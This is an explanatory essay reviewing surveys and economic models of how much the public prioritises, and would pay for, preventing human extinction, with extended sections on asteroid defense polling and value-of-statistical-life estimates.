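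People may give preventing extinction low priority because they doubt that prevention can achieve much. Cutting the risk of extinction from 5% to 2.5% would save 200 million lives in expectation, while cutting it by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000. Someone who expects the smaller effect from a very expensive programme may reasonably prefer to spend the money on hospitals. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine such beliefs closely. Some of the 92.4% who said that humanity could reduce the risk may have thought the possible reduction was tiny, or doubted that anyone could identify the right measures. Others may think extinction is inevitable and that lowering the risk now would only delay it.

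Fatalism may be quite common. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent global dangers or ignore them. Matthew Billet, one of the researchers, told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. Such a person could think the end is 90% likely and still see no reason for the government to prevent it.

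People may also set a high bar because they feel a duty towards those who are suffering now. Since extinction this century would also kill people alive today, this duty would have to favour people who are certainly in need now over people who may be in danger later. Many people do seem to think this way. They might feel, for example, that a parent whose child can't get treatment has a claim on the health service that a possible victim of a future disaster doesn't have, even if preventing the disaster would be expected to help more people. Coleman and colleagues say a notable limitation of their work is that they did not rigorously measure how much weight their participants gave to people who already exist.

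People may also distrust estimates of the probability of extinction. The experiment asked them to imagine a risk with a known probability, but nobody can measure whether the chance of extinction from some cause is one in 16,000 or a hundred times lower. Invented estimates could easily mislead a voter who gave top priority to every danger that someone put at one in 16,000. Requiring a probability of 20% or 30% before giving a danger top priority is a crude defence against this, and a risky one, because a real danger could kill everyone before the evidence for it became that strong.

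### How much the estimates depend on the question

There is good reason to distrust lay estimates of extinction risk, because they vary greatly with how the question is asked. The American median of 5% came from asking for a percentage. It looks well informed because it is close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 extinction risk specialists that Coleman and colleagues cite, but other ways of asking produce very different answers.

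The organisers of a forecasting tournament also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Many people who write "5%" probably mean only that something is very unlikely, and 5% feels close to the bottom of the scale.

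Whether the public neglects extinction depends heavily on which of these estimates people believe. A 5% risk implies 400 million expected deaths this century, while a risk of 1 in 15 million implies about 530. By the expected-value standard, sixth place would be hard to justify at 5% for someone who cares about future generations, and far too high at 1 in 15 million for someone who counts only deaths. It isn't clear that people believe either number. In a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, the median estimate for the next 100 years was again 5%, but a fifth of respondents typed 0, and dozens volunteered that they rarely or never think about the subject.

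Estimates for a single cause can even exceed estimates for all causes together. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) cite an earlier American survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, in which the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. That is three times the median that Coleman and colleagues found in two American samples for extinction from any cause. AI is one of those causes, so a consistent person could not give it the higher figure. Different people answered the two surveys, but a more likely explanation for the gap is that naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine. The control group in the training experiment, whose question mentioned nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics, also gave a higher median (12%) than the samples in the table whose median was 5%.

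Surveys agree more on which causes of extinction people consider most likely than on the percentage who choose each one. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had let people choose up to three causes from a list. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 55%, while 38% chose climate change and 17% chose AI. The percentage for AI was nearly twice as high when it appeared on a list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted, or may fear looking silly if they mention it.

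People sound less worried about extinction when asked when it will happen than when asked how likely it is. Schubert and colleagues mention two older studies in which a slight majority didn't expect humanity to go extinct at all, and most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. In another early study, which Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% gave a time frame of 100 years or less. These answers are compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction this century, because someone who gives that estimate still expects humanity to survive the century.

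People sound more worried when they are asked how concerned they are. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that 46% of respondents to one poll were concerned about AI causing human extinction. This doesn't contradict the low rank of AI in the British survey, because people can be concerned about something they think very improbable, as most people who buy fire insurance are.

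Who is surveyed matters as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered the same questions before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went ahead unimpeded. The audience had chosen to attend, so this figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

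Unstable estimates could also explain the experiments more simply. If someone who answers "5%" could easily have said 0.1% or 20%, her answer can't be a strong guide to her priorities. In the 2018 survey, people who gave higher estimates did want the government to give extinction more priority, but the correlation was under 0.2. We would expect a correlation that weak if people ignored probabilities when setting priorities, or if they relied on a rough sense of the danger that their stated percentages captured badly. Nobody has yet tested which explanation is right by changing people's sense of how likely extinction is and then measuring both their priorities and how much they would pay to prevent it.

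The largest study now under way may help with part of this. The US National Science Foundation is funding the Oregon Research Institute (ORI), a behavioural research centre, to run it from May 2025 to April 2028. According to ORI's *The End of the World*, the team will use nationally representative surveys, experiments, focus groups and interviews to study how the public regards extinction and the catastrophes that could lead to it. The team plans to ask whether people see a need for action once they consider what it would take away from work on other global problems, including basic needs and less extreme hazards. It will also study people who are indifferent to extinction or welcome it. Such people made up about a third of each sample in which Coleman and colleagues asked whether extinction would be good or bad. ORI lists no results yet.

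## Public support and payment for asteroid defense

Estimates of extinction risk vary so much with question wording that it is hard to tell whether people respond to probability at all. Asteroids make a cleaner test because astronomers can track an asteroid's orbit and calculate its chance of hitting Earth. Space agencies can also act on what they find. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deflected a harmless asteroid by crashing into it. Nobody causes an asteroid, so people's views on stopping one don't depend on what they think of an enemy, an industry or a government.

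The odds of an impact depend heavily on the asteroid's size. The table shows rounded intervals between impacts that planetary scientists commonly use, and the true rates could differ by a factor of about two.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance in a typical century | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | Can destroy a city |
| 140 metres | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | Can devastate a region |
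| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 | Can threaten civilization |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Mass extinction |

Most impacts harm few people, because oceans and thinly populated land cover most of the planet. An asteroid about 50 metres wide exploded over Siberia in 1908 and flattened roughly 800 square miles of forest, but killed few people.

The danger from the largest asteroids is now lower than the table suggests. According to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, Congress ordered NASA in 1998 to find 90% of the kilometre-size asteroids near Earth, which it did within 12 years. None of these is on course to hit Earth in the next century. If the undiscovered tenth account for a tenth of the original risk, the chance of a kilometre-size asteroid hitting Earth this century is about 1 in 70,000. Congress set the same target for "city killers" in 2005, but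 NASA has not yet reached it. The remaining danger is therefore mostly to cities and regions, and a poll that mentions only "asteroids" doesn't show whether respondents are picturing a ruined city or human extinction.

### How much support there is

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans twice what NASA should work on. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports that 60% of 10,329 US adults called monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth a top priority, and another 30% called it important but a lower priority. It ranked first of nine tasks, ahead of monitoring the climate (50%) and sending astronauts to the Moon (12%) or Mars (11%). In Pew's 2018 survey of 2,541 people, 62% called monitoring asteroids a top priority and 63% said the same of monitoring the climate (Axios, *By the numbers*, 2018).

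Democrats and Republicans nearly agree on asteroids, with 64% and 57% calling them a top priority. About 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans said the same of monitoring the climate. This is some evidence that people don't quarrel over blame for asteroids as they do for other dangers.

The Planetary Society's *Polling data supports planetary defense activities* reports strong support for NASA's asteroid detection in a February 2021 Morning Consult poll of 2,200 US adults. The society campaigns for such work, but its description is consistent with Pew's results.

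Support looks weaker when the question is about funding. In February 2023, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023, *Popular Impact*) surveyed 1,490 people in Britain and 1,481 in the United States through two online platforms. They asked whether funding for planetary defense (finding and stopping dangerous asteroids) should rise, fall or stay the same. Overall, 35% wanted an increase, 12% a cut and 53% no change. Among the Americans, 40% wanted an increase, compared with the 60% in Pew's sample who called monitoring a top priority. Few participants probably knew how much the government spends now, since only 28% had heard of DART five months after its impact.

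### What changes support for a mission

Melamed and colleagues ran two experiments in the same survey. In one, each participant read one of five short texts before answering the funding question. The control text described planetary defense neutrally. Three others each added a benefit: growth in the space industry, international prestige, or military uses for the technology. The fifth stressed that the money would not be available for other government programmes.

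None of the texts made much difference. On a five-point scale from "greatly reduce" to "greatly increase", the industry text raised average support by 0.08 and the military text by 0.05, while the text about other programmes lowered it by 0.08 and the prestige text by 0.11. Only the prestige effect was significant at the 5% level, and it was the opposite of what the researchers' theory predicted. After they adjusted for participants' characteristics and views on space, the industry and military effects grew to 0.14 and 0.09 and became significant, while the other two shrank and were not significant. Because the experiment was randomized, the unadjusted comparison deserves at least equal weight, particularly as reading the texts could have influenced some of the views used in the adjustment.

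The other experiment had larger effects. Each participant rated three imaginary missions to deflect an asteroid. The missions varied at random in whether countries acted together or one acted alone, whether the spacecraft rammed the asteroid or carried a nuclear explosive, and whether it launched early or late. A joint, early mission to ram the asteroid scored 3.99 out of 5. Ratings were 0.56 lower when one country acted alone, 0.59 lower when the spacecraft launched late, and 0.65 lower when it carried a nuclear explosive.

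By the researchers' estimates, a mission with one unfavoured feature would still score between 3.3 and 3.4, above the neutral point of 3, and it would take two to bring the score below 3. These estimates don't justify their conclusion that a mission needs all three favoured features to keep the public's support.

### Whether support follows the odds and the damage

Neither experiment varied the probability of an impact or the damage it would do. This is surprising, because Melamed and colleagues model public support as an expected-value calculation that includes both, subtracts the cost, and adds any side benefits. They tested the side benefits and hinted at the cost.

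They did ask participants how likely an asteroid impact was in their lifetime, with options from under 1% to over 75%. Each step up this scale was associated with 0.08 points more support for funding. The paper states at one point that it found no such link, but the link appears in its regression table and its conclusion relies on it. People at the top of the scale would be only 0.3 to 0.4 points more supportive than people at the bottom, although they considered an impact more than 75 times as likely.

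Even this weak relationship may not be causal. Men gave much lower estimates of the probability than other participants, yet were more in favour of funding. People who wanted their country to give space activities more priority also favoured funding, so some of the support may reflect enthusiasm for space.

The best evidence on how people respond to changing odds comes from a much smaller exercise, described in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015). In November 2014, a network of universities and museums held two day-long forums for NASA, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. Participants read background material, watched a planetarium show and discussed the options in small groups. They then voted on how to respond to an approaching asteroid, and voted again after the organisers changed its size, timing or probability of impact. They could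 choose several responses at once or choose no action, which meant the risk wasn't worth the resources.

| Asteroid | Chance of impact | No action | Ram it | Nuclear explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 metres, 4 years away | 75% | 4% | 67% | 57% |
| The same | 25% | 6% | 62% | 41% |
| 500–1,000 metres, 4 years away | 75% | 5% | 42% | 86% |
| Continental damage, 20 years away | 50% | 2% | 60% | 73% |
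| The same | 10% | 21% | 49% | 41% |
| "Planet-killer", 20 years away | 10% | 6% | 48% | 70% |
| The same | 50% | 6% | 44% | 75% |
| "Planet-killer", 50–100 years away | 10% | 15% | 43% | 39% |

When the chance of a continental disaster fell from 50% to 10%, the share choosing no action rose from 2% to 21%. At the same 10% chance, only 6% chose no action against a planet-killing asteroid 20 years away. This is roughly what expected value predicts, since a lower probability weakens the case for acting and a larger disaster strengthens it. Raising the chance of the planet-killing impact from 10% to 50% did not change the share choosing no action, but 94% already chose to act at 10%.

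The nuclear votes are harder to interpret because participants were told in the background material that a nuclear explosive might be the only thing that worked on asteroids over a kilometre wide. They may have chosen it for large objects more because of the briefing than out of concern about the damage. Still, the votes suggest that the dislike of nuclear missions in the 2023 survey could fade when people have a large asteroid in mind.

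The organisers also asked each time whether the new facts would change people's recommendations, which invited people to change them. About 90 people voted on each of the longer-term scenarios, and Tomblin and colleagues warn against generalising the results to the American public. The lowest probability in any scenario was 10%, about 7,000 times the chance of a kilometre-size impact this century. People who distinguish 50% from 10% may still treat one in 7,000 and one in 70,000 as the same.

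### Why people back protection against something they think unlikely

Melamed and colleagues cite a survey by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman in which Americans compared 100 public risks and placed an asteroid impact second from last in likelihood. Monitoring asteroids ranks at or near the top in Pew's polls, but the two findings may not conflict.

Pew's respondents were comparing NASA's tasks with one another, so someone who thinks an impact very unlikely could still consider watching for asteroids a better use of a space agency than landing on Mars. They also rated each task separately, so they could call several a top priority. Preventing extinction came sixth in the ranking by Coleman and colleagues, which also included healthcare and education. Asteroid monitoring would probably rank no higher on that list.

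The scale of the possible disaster can also justify some protection, though less than people might assume. If a kilometre-size impact would kill 2 billion people and has a 1 in 70,000 chance of happening this century, the expected toll is about 29,000 deaths, roughly as many as die on the world's roads in nine days. Counting only those deaths, a modest programme may well be worth its cost, but it should not take priority over road safety.

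People may also think an impact is less likely than other dangers without thinking it is rare. In the 2023 survey, more than half the participants put the chance of an impact in their lifetime at 1% or more. The researchers treated the lowest option as the accurate one, which is right for a global disaster. But the chance that a 50-metre object will strike somewhere during an 80-year lifetime is about 8%, so a participant thinking of that kind of impact would have been right to choose 10%.

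Finally, people may support asteroid defense because it is much easier to picture than a way of preventing nuclear war. A telescope finds the object and a spacecraft pushes it aside. People who doubt that governments can do anything about extinction in general may still believe they can stop an asteroid. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, which would require telling some respondents that deflection works and others that it might not.

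### The missing payment study

No published stated-preference study seems to have estimated how much people would pay for asteroid defense. Priority polls can't provide that estimate, because they don't specify a price or a reduction in risk. Someone who calls asteroid monitoring a top priority may assume that NASA would pay for it by dropping a Moon mission, at no cost to her.

NASA's planetary defense office gets around $150 million a year, a little over a dollar per American household. People could support spending that little even if they were barely concerned about asteroids, so the polls can't show whether they would pay more.

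The forums came a little closer to measuring what people would pay. After learning that a space telescope would cost several hundred million dollars, 88% of participants voted for it over cheaper ground-based options. Tomblin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much cost influenced the votes or whether participants would have accepted a higher cost. Nobody told participants what their own share would be.

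In the 2023 survey, participants divided an imaginary disaster budget, not their own money, before and after reading and answering questions about asteroids. They gave planetary defense about 10.5% the first time and about 3 percentage points more the second time, mostly taken from infectious diseases. The survey had no control group, so the rise may reflect the attention to asteroids more than anything participants learned.

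The one payment study that could pass for a study of asteroid defense is Korean research on space debris, included in the OECD's *The Economics of Space Sustainability*. It valued the country's public Earth-observation satellites at $388.7 million over ten years, or about 75 cents per Korean a year. The benefit in that study is what the satellites provide, such as weather forecasts, which Koreans use every day. Their answers therefore do not measure what anyone would pay to lower the chance of a catastrophe that will probably never happen in their lifetime.

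A good survey about asteroid defense would be easier to design than one about extinction in general, because respondents could vote on a tax to pay for a real telescope, and researchers could tell them what size of object it would find and how much it would reduce the risk. A new space telescope at $800 million would cost each American household about $6, once. Researchers could vary that price, and describe a city-destroying asteroid to half of the respondents and a civilization-threatening one to the rest.

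### What detection telescopes are worth

Economists can estimate whether a telescope is worth buying without asking the public about asteroids. According to the Darden School of Business, Asa Palley, who teaches there, and four co-authors built a decision tree with more than 200 branches for a study in *Management Science*, covering factors such as an asteroid's size, where it lands and how much warning people get. They then asked how much a government would have to value saving a life for two telescopes to be worth their cost.

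The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which costs about $700 million to build and run, is worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million. Adding NASA's planned NEO Surveyor, an $800 million space telescope, is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $3 million. Both telescopes are easily worth their cost at the $14.2 million per life that the US road safety agency uses. If saving lives were the only benefit, these thresholds would imply that the first telescope saves about 590 lives in expectation and the second about 270 more. The true numbers may be lower because the model also counts damage to property and the environment.

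Most of the telescopes' benefit comes from small asteroids. Those of 140 metres or less together pose a greater threat than those of 500 metres or more, partly because there are far more of them and partly because astronomers have already found nearly all the big ones. The economic case for the telescopes therefore depends more on the risk of losing a city than on the risk of extinction.

The study shows what a government should fund if it accepts a given value of life, but it can't show that taxpayers hold that value when the danger is an asteroid. One reason to doubt that they do is that the United States pays for the NEO Surveyor, but an undetected asteroid could fall anywhere. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If the model counts deaths worldwide, as its subject suggests, a voter who cared only about American lives would need to value each at roughly $28 million to want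 the first telescope and over $70 million to want the second as well.

Voters probably care about protecting other countries too. Participants in the 2023 survey felt the strongest duty to protect their own country, but on average they also felt some duty to protect allies, neutral countries and even rivals. A payment survey could measure how much people would pay for that wider protection.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

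In early 2025, the public saw the estimated odds of a real asteroid hitting Earth rise and then fall to almost zero. On 30 January, *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025) put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at about 1%. None of the other 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids had a chance above 1 in 1,000. The figure had reached 2.3% when *Do You Need to Worry About an Asteroid Hitting Earth?* (Kluger, 2025) described the object as 130 to 300 feet across, large enough for local destruction but not a global catastrophe. According to *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (NASA, 2025), the estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations halved it the next day, and by 25 February it was 0.001%.

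The odds rose before they fell because astronomers begin with a wide range of possible paths, a few of which hit Earth. As observations rule out paths that miss, those that hit become a larger share of the remainder, so the probability climbs. It drops almost to zero once observations rule out the paths that hit. A rising probability in the early weeks is therefore common for an asteroid that will miss. Scientific American wrote of an "increasingly befuddled public", but this was a journalist's impression, not a measurement.

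Participants in the 2023 survey preferred to launch soon after an asteroid's discovery, even though early launches are more likely to be unnecessary. When 2024 YR4's estimated chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3%, a launch would have had a 97% chance of being unnecessary. The 2023 question gave no probability, so the answers don't show whether participants would have wanted to launch at 3%.

Tim Titus, a scientist at the US Geological Survey, called the episode "a real-life test of the asteroid warning protocols" in USGS's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 possible impact raised eyebrows* (2025). No polling organisation seems to have asked people at the time how worried they were or what they would pay to deflect the asteroid. Such polls could have tested whether willingness to pay follows the probability of impact, which tripled and then fell by a factor of about 3,000 while the expected damage from an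 impact stayed much the same. If it did, willingness to pay would have risen and then fallen almost to zero within a month. Polls would also have needed to ask how much news people had seen, because coverage grew along with the odds and could have raised concern by itself.

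## What the value of a statistical life implies people would pay

Without payment surveys about asteroids or extinction, economists have inferred what people would pay from how they protect their own lives. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000 more pay. On average, one of them will die, and together they have received $10 million. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, although no worker agreed to die for that sum. Each put a price only on a very small risk:

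$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10 million.

Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from behaviour or from surveys, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* To use behaviour, they compare wages in dangerous and safe jobs, or look at what people spend on airbags, smoke alarms and bike helmets. To use surveys, they ask a representative sample what they would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying this year, often 1 in 10,000. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. Wages can mislead because workers may misjudge the danger and because people who mind risk least tend to take the riskiest jobs. In surveys, the amount people say they would pay varies too little with the size of the cut. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

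At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). The public's median estimate of extinction risk this century was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how researchers asked. Removing the risk would be worth $500,000 to someone who believed the higher estimate and 67 cents to someone who believed the lower one.

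### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the danger that advanced AI could kill everyone. He compared this risk with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people and businesses limited their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort to reduce it could be worthwhile.

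Jones accepts that the analogy is limited, and says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The 4% loss is also weak evidence of what people would pay to prevent a catastrophe, because much of it came from people staying at home to avoid catching the disease, which protected them whether or not anyone else did the same. If giving up that output prevented 1.3 million deaths, as many as occurred, the country gave up roughly $650,000 of output per life saved, far less than $10 million. If it prevented fewer, the amount per life was higher. GDP also leaves out harms such as lost schooling and loneliness.

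For the main calculation, Jones built a model of people who care only about their own lives and face a single danger at the end of ten years. They can spend part of their income to reduce it, but some of the risk remains however much they spend:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*x*</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the baseline risk, *x* is spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. With unlimited spending, the risk falls to (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub>. Jones's central case has a baseline risk of 1% and φ at one half, so no amount of spending could bring the risk below 0.5%. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

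The best share of GDP to spend each year, *s*, is approximately

*s* ≈ φδ<sub>0</sub>*v* − 1/(ξ*T*).

In this formula, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 years' consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones uses about 120 because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because Jones discounts the future slightly. *T* is the ten years of spending, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, which he sets at one half.

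For a baseline risk of 1%, the first term is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 60% of GDP. The second term, which allows for the limited effect of the spending, is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 20%, so the difference is 40% of GDP. For a baseline risk of 0.5%, the first term falls to 30% and the difference to 10%.

| Baseline risk | Approximate share of GDP | Share from the full model | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
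| 2% | 100% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 1% | 40% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |

The approximation works only for small shares. It ignores diminishing returns, which alone would lower the 40% to about 21%. It also ignores that each dollar given up matters more as people give up more, which accounts for the rest of the fall to 15.8%. In the full model, halving the baseline risk from 1% to 0.5% roughly halves optimal spending. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, optimal spending is zero, because the risk removed by even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar.

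Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. He told his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that even at a probability of 1% "we're willing to take actions that are economically large and meaningful".

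### Checking the model against the basic sum

Jones's central result seems too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, or 1.6 years of GDP per person, and would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At Jones's own value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of what it would cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in years of consumption, which makes giving up income look about ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same units, the best level of spending in his central case is zero. A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Under his assumptions, spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 a person, would eliminate half of the removable half of a 1% risk, a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth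 $25,000 a person.

These figures come from Jones's March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the version published later that year, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That could be right if reducing the risk is much cheaper than he assumes, and nobody has good data on the cost. At $10 million a life, a programme is worth its cost if every $1,000 spent per person cuts each person's chance of death by at least 1 in 10,000. In Jones's central case, the first $1,000 cuts it by less than half that much.

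### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley assume that protection is much cheaper. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter, because the method agencies use for road safety supports the extra spending.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one in the next decade would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

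Their proposed programme includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, an American's risk of dying would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that would save an expected 181,500 lives.

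At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the whole benefit comes ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it would go to people already alive. With what they consider more reasonable assumptions (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1.

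The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgment, and it implies that each dollar is about eleven times as effective at preventing deaths as the first dollars in Jones's central case. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is 3% of the risk if the risk is 1.85% per decade, but a third of it if the risk is a tenth as large.

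### One's own safety and the survival of future generations

Besides their own safety, people may pay for things that would hardly benefit them. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. It would save very few of the people alive today, so it would have little value under the methods used to value road safety, but it could preserve humanity's future.

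Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should also count what citizens would pay for altruistic reasons, and should fund refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. The usual objection to counting altruism is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, so the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations would not have to pay for the refuges.

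The $5 is an illustration, and no survey supports it. Shulman and Thornley expect that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, could persuade people to pay more. They cite an experiment in which a larger share of people found extinction uniquely bad when reminded about the long term, but the participants weren't asked for money. Shulman and Thornley also think a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would be democratically unacceptable, because it would impose extreme burdens on people alive now.

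### Why the inference may fail

Applying a value of a statistical life estimated from risks of 1 in 10,000 to a risk of several percent means multiplying the payment by hundreds. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk can easily afford to pay a similar sum to avoid one. At the same rate, she would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, which is about 18 years of average consumption. She doesn't have that much money, and each $1,000 she gives up is a greater loss to her than the one before. People on low incomes reach their limit at much smaller risks, which a single national average doesn't show.

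Models can allow for income limits, but their results then depend heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for everyone and could use AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year, at some risk of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk if risk aversion is 1, a 0.28% risk if it is 1.5, and a risk of about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) Growiec and Prettner treat all three levels of risk aversion as plausible, but warn that these values come from individuals' choices and may not describe how humanity should treat a risk to its survival.

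The amount people would pay to avert one catastrophe also can't simply be added to the amounts they would pay to avert others. The economists Martin and Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* that willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe rises when others threaten too. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (2017), they extend the analysis to events that cause deaths as well as economic losses. They argue that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down because decisions about different catastrophes affect one another. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid this problem by valuing their measures as one package.

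The other difficulty is that everybody would die at once. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) separates a person's ordinary risk of dying from the risk that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person has no reason to treat them differently, because she dies either way. Someone who also cares about her descendants does, because her children could survive her death but not human extinction. Growiec and Prettner say that reproduction "hedges" individual mortality.

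How much people discount the future, meaning how much less they value something because it comes later, depends partly on how much they value their descendants' lives. Suppose that in a given year each person has a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct. Leaving aside other reasons for impatience, a selfish person discounts the future by about 1.1% a year. If births replace deaths, the head of a family who values her descendants' lives as much as her own discounts it by only 0.1%, because only the extinction risk affects her rate.

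This suggests that wage data understate what a parent would pay to prevent extinction, since a worker who takes a dangerous job expects his family to survive him. But the model doesn't estimate by how much. It also treats births as making up for deaths, which is reasonable for family size but not for how a parent feels about losing a child. Even a parent who cared nothing for later generations might pay several times as much for a measure against catastrophe as for her own safety alone, because it would also protect her partner and children.

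Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic, concluding that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. The effect is probably small at the risks most people discuss. Raising the yearly risk from 0.01% to 0.1% adds about 0.09 percentage points to the discount rate, while economic models commonly use rates of around 5%. The same increase in risk makes a programme that removes half the risk ten times as valuable. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for measures that people believe will work, which are the ones a payment survey would ask about.

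### What people say they would pay

Surveys about pandemics and climate change allow a rough comparison with the inferred sums. For *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* (2020), Himmler, van Exel and colleagues asked 3,140 people in six European countries in early 2018 how much extra tax they would pay each month for an international system to detect and contain outbreaks. After practising by valuing a pair of shoes, participants marked on a scale from €0 to €200 what they would definitely pay and what they definitely wouldn't, then chose an exact amount in between.

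The average stated willingness to pay was €21.80 per household per month, and the median was €10. The median is about 0.3% of the sample's average household income, far below the 11% of world income that the median American wanted spent on reducing extinction risk. Both figures exclude sums above 5% of income and answers of zero that the researchers read as protests, such as those from people who thought the government should pay. According to *Study on willingness to pay for an international warning system*, the share answering zero ranged from 7.3% in Italy to 23.2% in Hungary, and most of these answers were protests.

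Himmler and colleagues deliberately did not tell respondents how much illness or death the system would prevent, because they wanted to capture how much safer people would feel. The answers therefore don't imply a value per life. Respondents also read about Ebola, SARS, bird flu and salmonella, not a pandemic that might kill billions.

There are more payment surveys on climate change. Bayes (2026), in *Willingness to Pay*, standardized the results of 27 studies and found that households would pay from $22 to $437 per year, with a median of $135. Some evidence suggests that these amounts depend on what people believe about the danger. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *The Perception and Valuation of the Risks of Climate Change*, surveyed more than 250 graduate students and found that those who expected higher temperatures or stronger hurricanes offered more to avoid warming.

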